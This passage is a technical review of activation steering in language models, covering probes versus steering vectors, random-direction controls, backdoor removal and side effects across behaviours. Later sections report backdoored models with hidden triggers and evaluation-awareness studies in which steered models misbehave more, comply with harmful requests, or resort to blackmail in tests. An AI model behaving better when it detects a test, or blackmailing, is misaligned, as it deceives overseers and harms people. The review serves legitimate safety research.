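Sadeghi and Becker used larger models and different questions, but the choice of examples most likely explains the contrast with Gemma. In their first group, the model already declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions, so their vector runs largely from answering to declining. Galeone and colleagues grouped questions by whether the thing exists. Gemma fabricated most of its answers about invented things, so the average for that group comes mostly from cases where Gemma was about to fabricate. It's not very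 surprising that adding their vector produces more fabrication. A fairer test of whether the same vector works for both detection and control would compare invented things that Gemma refused to describe with invented things that it made up answers about.

### Wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied a less clear-cut kind of error. Liu sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 10,178 medical exam questions. If at least six of the ten were right, Liu labelled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". Over 99% of wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right. About 31% of the wrong answers got this label. Liu uses the word to describe behaviour and doesn't claim that too much thinking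 caused the errors.

A probe on the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "other". It detected only 34% of the overthinking errors and correctly classified 90% of the rest, for a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. (The abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced figure, but the results section shows that it is plain accuracy.) A second probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers, did better, at 81.5%. It is also more relevant to steering, which is meant to turn wrong answers into right ones.

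Liu's basic steering vector is the average activation for correct answers minus the average for overthinking, scaled to a length of 1. Liu also tried the probe's weights, several layers at once, vectors from the end of the question, and combinations of up to five directions. Liu tested 29 configurations in total, nearly all on the same 1,273 new questions. None gave a significant gain, and the largest gain was 1.8 points. The main targeted version, which predicted the model's type of error and then added the matching vector, changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4).

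Steering affected the model's answers but did not raise accuracy. Seven of the 29 configurations lowered accuracy by more than chance would readily explain, and in the three that Liu examined in full, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so there was room for improvement. Nine configurations on a Qwen model did no better, changing accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

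To check that the code worked, Liu used it to steer refusal. Steering away from compliance raised the number of refusals on 50 borderline prompts from 4 to as many as 9, and steering towards compliance made little difference. Seven prompts drew more refusals when steered away from compliance than when steered towards it, and none drew fewer, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The code can therefore steer the model, but this test doesn't show that Liu chose a good layer and strength for the medical questions. The refusal test used layers 26 to 28 and strengths of 2 to 6, while most of the medical steering used layer 16 and a strength of 1.5 or less.

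### The case for entanglement

Liu attributes the failure to entanglement, meaning that the direction for overthinking overlaps with computation the model needs to answer at all, so steering breaks about as much as it fixes. Three pieces of evidence support this.

One is a specificity ratio, which Liu introduced for the purpose. Besides overthinking, Liu sorted errors into those from wrong facts and those from faulty logic, and made a vector for each type, always pointing from the errors to correct answers. The average of the three vectors is the shared direction $\bar v$. The specificity of a vector $v_m$ is the share of its squared length that is perpendicular to $\bar v$:

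$$\text{specificity}_m = \frac{\|v_m - \text{proj}_{\bar v}\, v_m\|^2}{\|v_m\|^2}$$

If the shared direction is (1, 0) and a vector is (3, 1), the perpendicular part is (0, 1), and the ratio of its squared length to the whole vector's is 1/10. Liu's error vectors had an average ratio of 0.119, so on average 88% of their squared length lay along the shared direction. The refusal vector had a ratio of 0.999, and Liu suggests that this difference may explain why steering works for refusal but not for overthinking.

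The ratio doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Three vectors of equal length with pairwise cosine $c$ have a specificity of $2(1-c)/3$. Liu's three had an average cosine of 0.82, which gives 0.12, so the ratio only reflects their similarity to each other. Even three perpendicular vectors would score no more than 0.67, because each contributes a third of the average. Refusal was left out of the average, and almost any unrelated direction left out this way would score close to 1, including a random one that steers nothing. When Liu put refusal into the average, the gap narrowed to 0.851 against 0.335.

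The second piece of evidence is that steering along the shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, from 65.1% to 53.0%, although the vector points towards correct answers. It corrected 28% of the wrong answers but made 34% of the right ones wrong, and there were more right answers to begin with. If overlap with the shared direction causes the harm, the targeted version should have lowered accuracy nearly as much, since its vectors overlap with that direction by 88% and were applied at the same layer and strength, but it changed accuracy by −0.2 points. (In a separate run on 300 questions, constant steering with a contrastive vector did lower accuracy by 8 points.) Liu doesn't explain the discrepancy.

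### What erasing the direction adds

The third piece of evidence is the best. Instead of adding the overthinking direction, Liu removed it at layer 16, leaving everything perpendicular to it unchanged:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

where $\hat d$ is the direction scaled to a length of 1. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with 177 right answers lost and 131 wrong ones repaired. For comparison, Liu erased ten random directions on 300 of the questions. Accuracy changed by +0.3 points on average, and by −2.0 in the worst case. Erasing the overthinking direction on the same 300 questions cost 3.9 points.

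Erasing the overthinking direction did more harm than erasing any of the ten random directions. If the direction were mostly noise, erasing it should have done no more harm than erasing a random one, so it seems to carry something that the model uses when it answers. Without this result, poor separability could explain the failure with no entanglement, because the probe is so weak that the vector might be mostly noise, and adding noise corrects nothing.

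The damage doesn't show that the error signal is entangled with something else. Liu concedes that the direction could itself be part of correct reasoning, in which case erasing it would cause the same damage. The control is also weak. Activations vary very little along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, so erasing one removes almost nothing. Erasing the average difference between any two groups of medical answers, such as long and short ones, might do as much damage as erasing the overthinking direction did. And with only ten random directions for comparison, the tested direction would do the most damage by chance one time in eleven.

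The paper's abstract calls this procedure LEACE, but according to a footnote, Liu didn't test the full method. LEACE, as published, removes everything a linear classifier could use to recognise a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Projecting out the average difference also prevents linear classifiers from recognising the concept, but it ignores how activations spread around their averages and can therefore disturb them more than LEACE would. A variant that partly allows for the spread led to a 2.1-point drop, which could be chance. The 3.6-point drop may therefore overstate the damage from a careful erasure.

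Poor separability remains a serious alternative explanation, or at least a second cause. Liu found that even moving activations by the exact difference between the two groups' averages brought only 58% of the overthinking examples closer to the correct group. Timing may matter as well. A probe at the end of the question, before the model starts its answer, had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%. The signal mostly appears while the model is writing, and the model may already have written the mistake by the time a probe can detect it.

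One intervention did raise accuracy, by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). Liu used the same labelled answers to train a small network that adjusts each activation according to its current value. The labels therefore contain some information useful for correction, although the network also made 104 correct answers wrong while fixing 140 wrong ones. Detection was also useful on its own. When Liu kept only the 60% of test answers that a correctness probe rated highest, accuracy was 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

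### Detection and control over hundreds of concepts

The gap between detection and control also appears for concepts other than errors. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. Most of the concepts were topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or simple features of text. Another language model gave the steered text three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

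| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Probes and differences in means detected concepts equally well, but probes steered less than half as well as differences in means. Choosing sparse autoencoder features for how well they detected a concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. A vector trained for both purposes detected about as well as a probe and steered far better, so a single vector can do both. Asking the model in the prompt worked better than any vector.

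Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They matched features to the tags that users of the Stack Exchange forums give their posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best 50 matches per forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, did in AxBench, though still worse than prompting. Removing a filter that favoured features with a direct effect on the output made little difference. Choosing features by what they detect was therefore enough to find ones that steer, at least among the clearest matches for popular topics.

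### Why a good probe can be a poor lever

One reason for the gap, found in statistics textbooks, is that the best direction for telling two groups apart can differ from the direction between their averages. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1), and the activations within each group have a variance of 9 along the first number and 1 along the second. A good classifier gives the noisy first number little weight and uses the direction (1/9, 1). The separability along this direction, the $d'$ of the previous section, is 1.05, against 0.63 along the line between the averages. But moving an activation along (1/9, 1) doesn't take it from one group's average to the other's, because the first number changes only one-ninth as much as the second.

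Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this matters, using a family of directions that runs from the classifier to the plain difference in means:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ is the within-group covariance and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that avoids noisy dimensions, and a large $\lambda$ gives the difference in means. A direction can appear to steer well merely because it disturbs the model more, so they compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

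In all three models, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or review sentiment was not the best for steering it. Detection peaked at a small $\lambda$, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference in means. Steering worked best at larger values of $\lambda$, closer to the difference in means. This ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, while for sentiment it steered about as well. Sadeghi and Becker measured steering by how far it moved the scores of answers or words, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

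This is strong evidence against reusing a probe's weights as a steering vector without testing them, but it doesn't explain either of the two failures. Galeone and colleagues used the difference in means, which is at the end of the family where steering should work best, and it still made Gemma fabricate more. Liu tested both kinds of vector, and neither improved accuracy.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, look at what happens after the push. For a small step along a vector $v$, they write the change in a concept's probability as a product:

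$$\Delta P(\text{concept}) \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\text{Corr}_p(r_c,\, Jv)$$

$Jv$ is the change that the step causes in every token's score, and $r_c$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Capacity, the first factor, is how strongly the step changes the output. Responsiveness is low when the concept's tokens have almost no probability before the step, or nearly all of it. Alignment measures whether the step raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to the others.

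One study measured capacity, responsiveness and alignment for 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering toward a concept could suppress it. The output was sensitive to only about 1% of the dimensions, and these dimensions varied with the text. Probes had less capacity than differences in means, which suggests that probes rely partly on information that later layers ignore.

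Shafran and Geva tested that idea by training "causal probes", which can use only the 128 directions with the most influence on later output. Steering scores rose by 17% in Llama and by as much as 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Like the work on sharp directions, this is evidence from an intervention. The result is of limited use to practitioners, though, because causal probes often did no better than the difference in means.

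The three factors may explain both failures, though nobody has measured them in either case. Galeone and colleagues found that detection made words such as "fictional" less likely and "The", a common start for a made-up answer, more likely, which would count as negative alignment. Steering has a more basic problem on the medical questions because correct answers, unlike refusals, have no typical words for a vector to raise. The correct letter changes from question to question, so no fixed vector can favour it every time, however well a probe recognises the mistakes.

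## Testing steering vectors against random directions

A steering vector can change behaviour in the intended way for reasons unrelated to the concept it is named after. Steering strongly in almost any direction disturbs a model, which may then refuse more or flatter less. To test the third assumption behind steering, that the effect is specific to the named concept, researchers also steer with random directions and check that the real vector has a larger effect. The result depends on which random directions they draw and how strongly they steer along them.

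### Switching off backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response trained into a model that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about people who download modified models, since whoever changed the weights could also have added a backdoor. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction behind refusals.

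One of the directions tested came from a probe that Anthropic had published for detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them.

A direction built from the trigger worked better, so steering can affect these backdoors to some extent. The probe's failure looks like another case of a direction that can be used for detection but not control. But a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know its trigger, and so can't build a direction from it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers from the backdoored action alone, by training steering vectors that produce the action and comparing them with sparse autoencoder features. This worked for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

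Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank a few letters, which it may still do well even when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. So when steering seems to have removed a backdoor, it may have done so by breaking the model.

### Equal disturbance instead of equal length

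The audit *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, August 2026) makes the most thorough use of random directions so far. It tests a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. On 128 questions, the vector raised the wanted answer's lead by an average of 4.23 logits.

Experimenters usually give their random vectors the same length as the real one. This can be unfair, because models are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. A random vector may affect sycophancy less simply because it affects everything less. Luo and colleagues instead chose each vector's strength so that all the vectors disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. They measured the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

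$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{cv}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a neutral prompt, $p$ is the model's normal prediction and $p_{cv}$ is its prediction when steered with vector $v$ at strength $c$. Every vector's divergence had to be between 0.09 and 0.11. For comparison, changing the probabilities of two words from 50–50 to 71–29 gives a divergence of about 0.10.

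For small pushes, the divergence is roughly

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly the predictions react to each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is 0.2, a strength of 1 gives the required 0.1. If it is only 0.002, the strength has to be 10. At equal strengths, the second vector would cause a hundredth of the disturbance, and the comparison would mostly measure that difference. With disturbance held equal, what remains is how much of it goes into the behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker matched their directions in a similar way. Luo and colleagues set every strength on the neutral prompts alone, so they couldn't tune the real vector to win.

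### Three families of random vectors

Luo and colleagues drew 320 vectors from each of three families. Plain random vectors can point anywhere. The second family consists of random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most, in case the real vector does well merely by lying among them. For the third family, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the vector from the original pairs, but tossed a coin for each pair to decide which member counted as positive:

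$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,\Delta_i$$

$\Delta_i$ is the activation difference of pair $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. These sign-randomised vectors are computed from the same data in the same way as the real vector, but lack the consistent labelling that should make it work.

| Family | Vectors that beat the real one | Effect exceeded by 5% of vectors | Corrected p-value | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector |
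|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 0 of 320 | 2.35 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | 0 of 320 | 3.84 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4 of 320 | 4.12 | 0.016 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the real vector passed against the first two families and narrowly failed against the third. It would have passed if two sign-randomised vectors had beaten it instead of four.

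Luo and colleagues also required the vector to do well on its worst questions, measured by the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes. That change was −1.5, so steering moved at least seven questions clearly the wrong way. The vector failed this test against all three families. Its p-value against plain random vectors was 0.97, so nearly all of those vectors did at least as well on their own worst questions. This is plausibly because a vector with little effect on sycophancy can't do much harm either.

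Plain random vectors still raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. If steering were perfectly linear, the effects of opposite vectors would cancel and this average would be close to zero. Disturbing Qwen in any direction therefore seems to make it slightly less sycophantic on these questions. But disturbance alone can't explain most of the real vector's effect, because reversing the vector lowered the score by 3.90, whereas disturbance would have moved the score the same way both times.

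### Why sign-randomised vectors resemble the real one

The four vectors that outperformed the real steering vector had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Since they pointed in similar directions to the real one, their better results don't show that unrelated directions work equally well.

Random signs can produce a near copy of the original vector. Suppose four pairs give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose average is (2, 0). Reversing the first pair changes the average to (1, −0.5), which is much shorter but still has a cosine of 0.89 with the original. Matching the disturbance then gives the shorter vector a higher strength, which removes most of the remaining difference.

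In general, the cosines are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}_i(\Delta_i\cdot u)}{\text{rms}_i(\|\Delta_i\|)}$$

where $u$ is the real vector scaled to a length of 1 and rms is the root mean square, a kind of average. $A$ is large when most of each difference lies along the real vector. For the anti-sycophancy pairs, the formula predicts 0.61, and the measured spread was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Luo and colleagues simulated the same procedure for three sets of pairs at seven layers each, in two Qwen models, and found spreads from 0.44 to 0.92.

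This is a problem for the test because $A$ is high when the pairs agree with one another, and Braun and colleagues linked such agreement to reliable steering. If all pairs gave the same difference, every sign-randomised vector would be either a copy of the real one or its reverse, and even a perfect vector would fail. Luo and colleagues maintain that the comparison is statistically valid as long as the two members of a pair are interchangeable when the label means nothing. However, the test can't limit the comparison to directions unlike the vector.

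Vectors that pointed in very different directions from the CAA vector still had much of its effect. Those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the CAA vector, which is an angle of more than 70 degrees, had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. These results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues measured the cosines only after seeing the main result. The families of vectors also differ in more than their cosines, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the angle.

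### What a failed test means

The anti-sycophancy vector failed Luo and colleagues' complete test, but this isn't evidence that it has no specific effect. To pass, a vector has to pass on both the average and the worst questions against all three families. They checked how large an effect the test on the average could detect, but they didn't do this for the worst questions. A vector with a real effect might usually fail that part, and therefore the whole test.

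Some steering vectors did pass the test in a later study, which used 512 test items and 999 random vectors per family. Vectors for making a model continue English text in French passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen, they raised the score by 12.5 on average and by 7.2 near the bottom of the range. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but failed in Qwen.

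The French vectors were tested against a different sign-randomised family. Luo and colleagues reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, which completely cancels anything that all the pairs have in common. In the earlier test of the anti-sycophancy vector, independent coin tosses set the signs, which leaves in some of what the pairs share. The French vectors' passes therefore don't show that a good vector could have passed the earlier test. They are also fragile, since none held up in a check that allowed for a slight bias in the random signs.

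### Correcting the user or contradicting the user

Even if a steering vector outperforms random directions, we still don't know what it does. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy might make a model correct mistaken users, or it might make the model contradict everyone. To distinguish these effects, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They steered Qwen and DeepSeek with vectors built from a new set of factual claims and scored each model in two ways.

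Steering raised all four scores for correcting mistaken users, but in three of the four cases it also lowered the score for giving the correct answer to users who were already right. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a general tendency to oppose the user. The training pairs may have contributed, because the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes".

Three human raters then judged the models' written answers. When steered, DeepSeek gave mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen improved by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance, even though it was the only model whose score on fixed answers had risen for mistaken users without falling for the others. Scores on fixed answers can therefore be a poor guide to both the benefits and the harms of steering. An automatic judge may not be a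 good substitute for human raters either. Luo and colleagues had planned to use a Gemma model, but it agreed too poorly with the raters to pass their calibration test.

### Whether an effect singles out one direction

Even a specific effect might not identify the direction that a model uses for a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never do so, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect. Their proof treats the model as linear near the original activation, so that adding $v$ changes the scores of the next tokens by $Jv$. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the output, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

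$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

If the output depends only on the first of two activation coordinates, adding the vector (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5), even though their cosine similarity is only about 0.2.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion is limited. Both vectors in the example work because they have the same 1 in the first position, and the 5 has no effect. So the result shows that a steering vector can contain an arbitrarily large component that does nothing, and that one can't read its meaning from the whole vector. It doesn't show that a model has several separate ways of producing the behaviour. The proof also requires directions that the output ignores, which Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't measure. They counted the directions in which the activations from 200 prompts varied, and that count can't exceed 199, regardless of how the model uses the other directions.

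The paper's main experiment added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The additions changed how strongly the text showed the trait by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional 0.2 cutoff for a negligible effect. But each addition had a length of 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of the steering vectors. If those were much longer, the additions hardly changed their direction. Even if they were short, the experiment left the whole original vector in place. A perpendicular vector that steered equally well by itself would have been much stronger evidence.

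In a second experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each steering vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the resulting texts differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. However, the sign of a direction of greatest variation is arbitrary, and reversing it should reverse the effect if the direction steers at all. The close match in all ten cases could therefore mean that neither vector had much effect.

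Venkatesh and Kurapath's check on token scores counts against the idea that most directions are inert. Perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vectors clearly changed the output, even if they left the measured traits mostly unchanged. In Qwen, adding one changed the scores 85% to 105% as much as steering did. This was about 0.7 times the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the ratio is below 1, but a ratio of 0.7 is expected from geometry alone, since two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and $1/\sqrt{2}$ is about 0.71. The ratios in Llama were somewhat lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, so some directions may matter less.

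The drop-off that Luo and colleagues measured is better evidence that a behaviour doesn't correspond to a single direction, because it shows how much effect each direction has on its own.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Developers already rely on random controls when they test their own models for safety. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so its developer can subtract a vector for "this is a test" and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, tried this on a model they had trained to write Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a program handles) during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed. Because they had trained in the difference, they knew how the steered model should behave, which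 nobody knows for a commercial model.

Anthropic used the method in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It made four vectors from pairs of prompts, including the pairs from Hua and colleagues, and subtracted each vector at all layers. It calls its controls random vectors, but it made them from pairs of everyday sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These controls are in one way a stricter test than random directions, because they represent something the model distinguishes.

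Only one of the four vectors had a clear effect in Anthropic's automated audits, in which another model plays out many scenarios. It contrasted "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with simply having a conversation. Subtracting it made Claude mention being tested less often and misbehave moderately more, mostly by going along with harmful requests. The other three vectors and the controls had substantially smaller effects. This is evidence that the effect is specific to that vector, but with four vectors and only a few controls, one vector could have stood out by chance. Anthropic also notes that Claude may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a situation is artificial. If so, subtracting the vector would weaken that ability in real use too, and the result would be little evidence about whether Claude behaves better because it is being tested.

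In three other tests, including one where the model can blackmail someone, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever vector Anthropic subtracted. This is only partly reassuring, since Claude's activations in the blackmail test still often showed signs that it recognised the test. In *Notes on Evaluation Awareness in Recent Anthropic System Cards*, Pan finds the same pattern in a later model, Claude Mythos, and considers the hidden awareness more worrying than the slight rise in misbehaviour.

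A team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on GLM-5, a model with public weights. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report, a control vector made from a pair of sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while with steering towards "top shelf" the model said it was in a test and didn't blackmail anyone.

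The shelf vector would therefore pass the same reversal check as the anti-sycophancy vector. Passing shows that the direction of steering matters, but not that the vector's name describes what it changes. Claude's results may differ partly because it almost never blackmailed anyone in its tests, so the control vectors had little to change. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real response to being tested. Steering with vectors built from dozens of unrelated sentence pairs, instead of a few, would show how often a vector about trains or shelves has as large an effect as the one that worked on Claude.

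## Steering one behaviour changes others

Steering can change behaviours it wasn't meant to affect. For example, a vector about bookshelves can change how often a model resorts to blackmail. Liu suspected that errors and reasoning are similarly entangled in medical answers, and visual concepts also overlap in image models.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of these side effects, tested 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. At strengths between −5 and 5, steering hardly affected scores on two knowledge tests. But raising the strength from −5 to 5 on a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed it by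 only 3.9%. Anthropic had chosen the features by the texts that activate them, but a feature's effect on the output may not match those texts.

Some side effects were welcome. Raising a feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores on all nine dimensions tested. But *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* later reported that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, but mostly suppressed unrelated output in fine-tuned ones. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) also found that feature steering substantially degraded performance even where it controlled the target behaviour.

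With 29 features and a handful of tests, Anthropic could show that side effects exist, but not whether they follow a pattern.

### A slope for every pair of behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in the side effects of steering. They steered three models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and scored 67 behaviours each time, including asking clarifying questions, writing unit tests and refusing borderline requests.

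Each steering vector is the average difference in activations between prompts that express a behaviour and prompts that suppress it, taken over about 50 pairs. Some vectors failed to shift even their own behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 usable vectors in the three models. The test prompts came in six sets of 16, including coding tasks, angry customers and borderline requests, because many behaviours appear only in certain situations. The models answered each prompt four times at each of five steering strengths. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

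For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores and averaged the slopes over the 96 prompts:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96} b_p, \qquad b_p = \frac{\text{Cov}_p(\alpha, s_j)}{\text{Var}(\alpha)}$$

Here $i$ is the steered behaviour, $j$ is the scored one and $b_p$ is the slope for prompt $p$. The slope is the covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together) of the strength $\alpha$ and the score $s_j$ over the 20 answers to that prompt, divided by the variance of $\alpha$. If the scores at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, the slope is 0.1. Multiplying it by 4, the width of the range, gives a total change of 0.4 points. The slopes for all pairs make up the cross-effect matrix, which has one row per steered behaviour and one column per scored one.

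Strong steering ruins text, which would change its scores on almost everything. Ong and colleagues therefore gave each vector the widest range of strengths at which every sampled answer passed two checks. An answer's perplexity (how surprising the unsteered model finds the text) could rise by at most 20%, and the text couldn't be too repetitive. Three vectors in Gemma 3 4B exceeded the limits a later check set for them, but they account for only 3.1% of that model's total side effects. The two checks rule out gibberish, but an answer can pass both and still reason badly.

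Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The side effects are therefore unlikely to come from disturbance alone, although the control covered only six test conditions with one random seed. The matrix contains thousands of comparisons with vectors that have another meaning, like the one about shelves, and many show an effect.

### Elaboration against terseness

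Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect after correcting for the number of tests. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B to explain its policies clearly when declining a request raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

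One pattern, how much the model elaborates, explained about 64% of the variance in each model. Some vectors make the model volunteer suggestions, give more examples, build up explanations in steps, and write less punchy, less minimal answers. Other vectors have the reverse effect.

This pattern could come from the scoring if the judge gives long answers higher scores for many behaviours, or if the behaviours overlap by definition, as "thoroughness" and "minimal answers" seem to. Ong and colleagues checked both possibilities. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the judge doesn't normally score the behaviours as one. Adjusting the scores for answer length didn't remove the pattern. Pairs of behaviours that exclude each other in ordinary text were no more common among the side effects than among all pairs.

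Even so, vectors that followed the pattern more strongly also tended to lengthen answers more, with a correlation of at least 0.93. Much of the pattern therefore amounts to changing answer length, but 43% to 50% of the significant side effects came mostly from something else.

The scores also depend on the judge, Gemma 4. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with it (rank correlation 0.93), but a human rater, one of the paper's authors, agreed well enough to meet a preset standard on only 4 of 15 behaviours. A side effect on "initiative" is therefore a change in what Gemma 4 scores as initiative, which may differ from what a person would call initiative.

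Steering can also change a model's abilities. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two Gemma 2 models. They used 15 measures in areas such as knowledge, mathematics, fluency, bias and safety. Side effects generally grew as the models expressed the intended concept more strongly. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. This suggests that the vector is entangled with what those scores measure, rather than disturbing the model in general.

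No steering method made models express concepts more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. One of the strongest methods raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale of 0 to 2 but lowered eleven rescaled measures by an average of 0.12. Yang and colleagues weight the eleven measures equally, so a developer who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

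### Opposite effects in the two directions

Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness makes it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty makes it less thorough. A plausible reason is that a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer that dwells on what the model doesn't know covers less of the question. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly changed the other, Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26%. When they split the prompts randomly in half, both halves gave the same pair of signs at least 95% of the time, so the pattern didn't come from a few unusual prompts.

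Researchers usually anticipate side effects by comparing steering vectors by their cosine. Cosine is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for the effect of $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ as for the effect of $v_j$ on behaviour $i$. No symmetric measure can predict a difference between these two effects.

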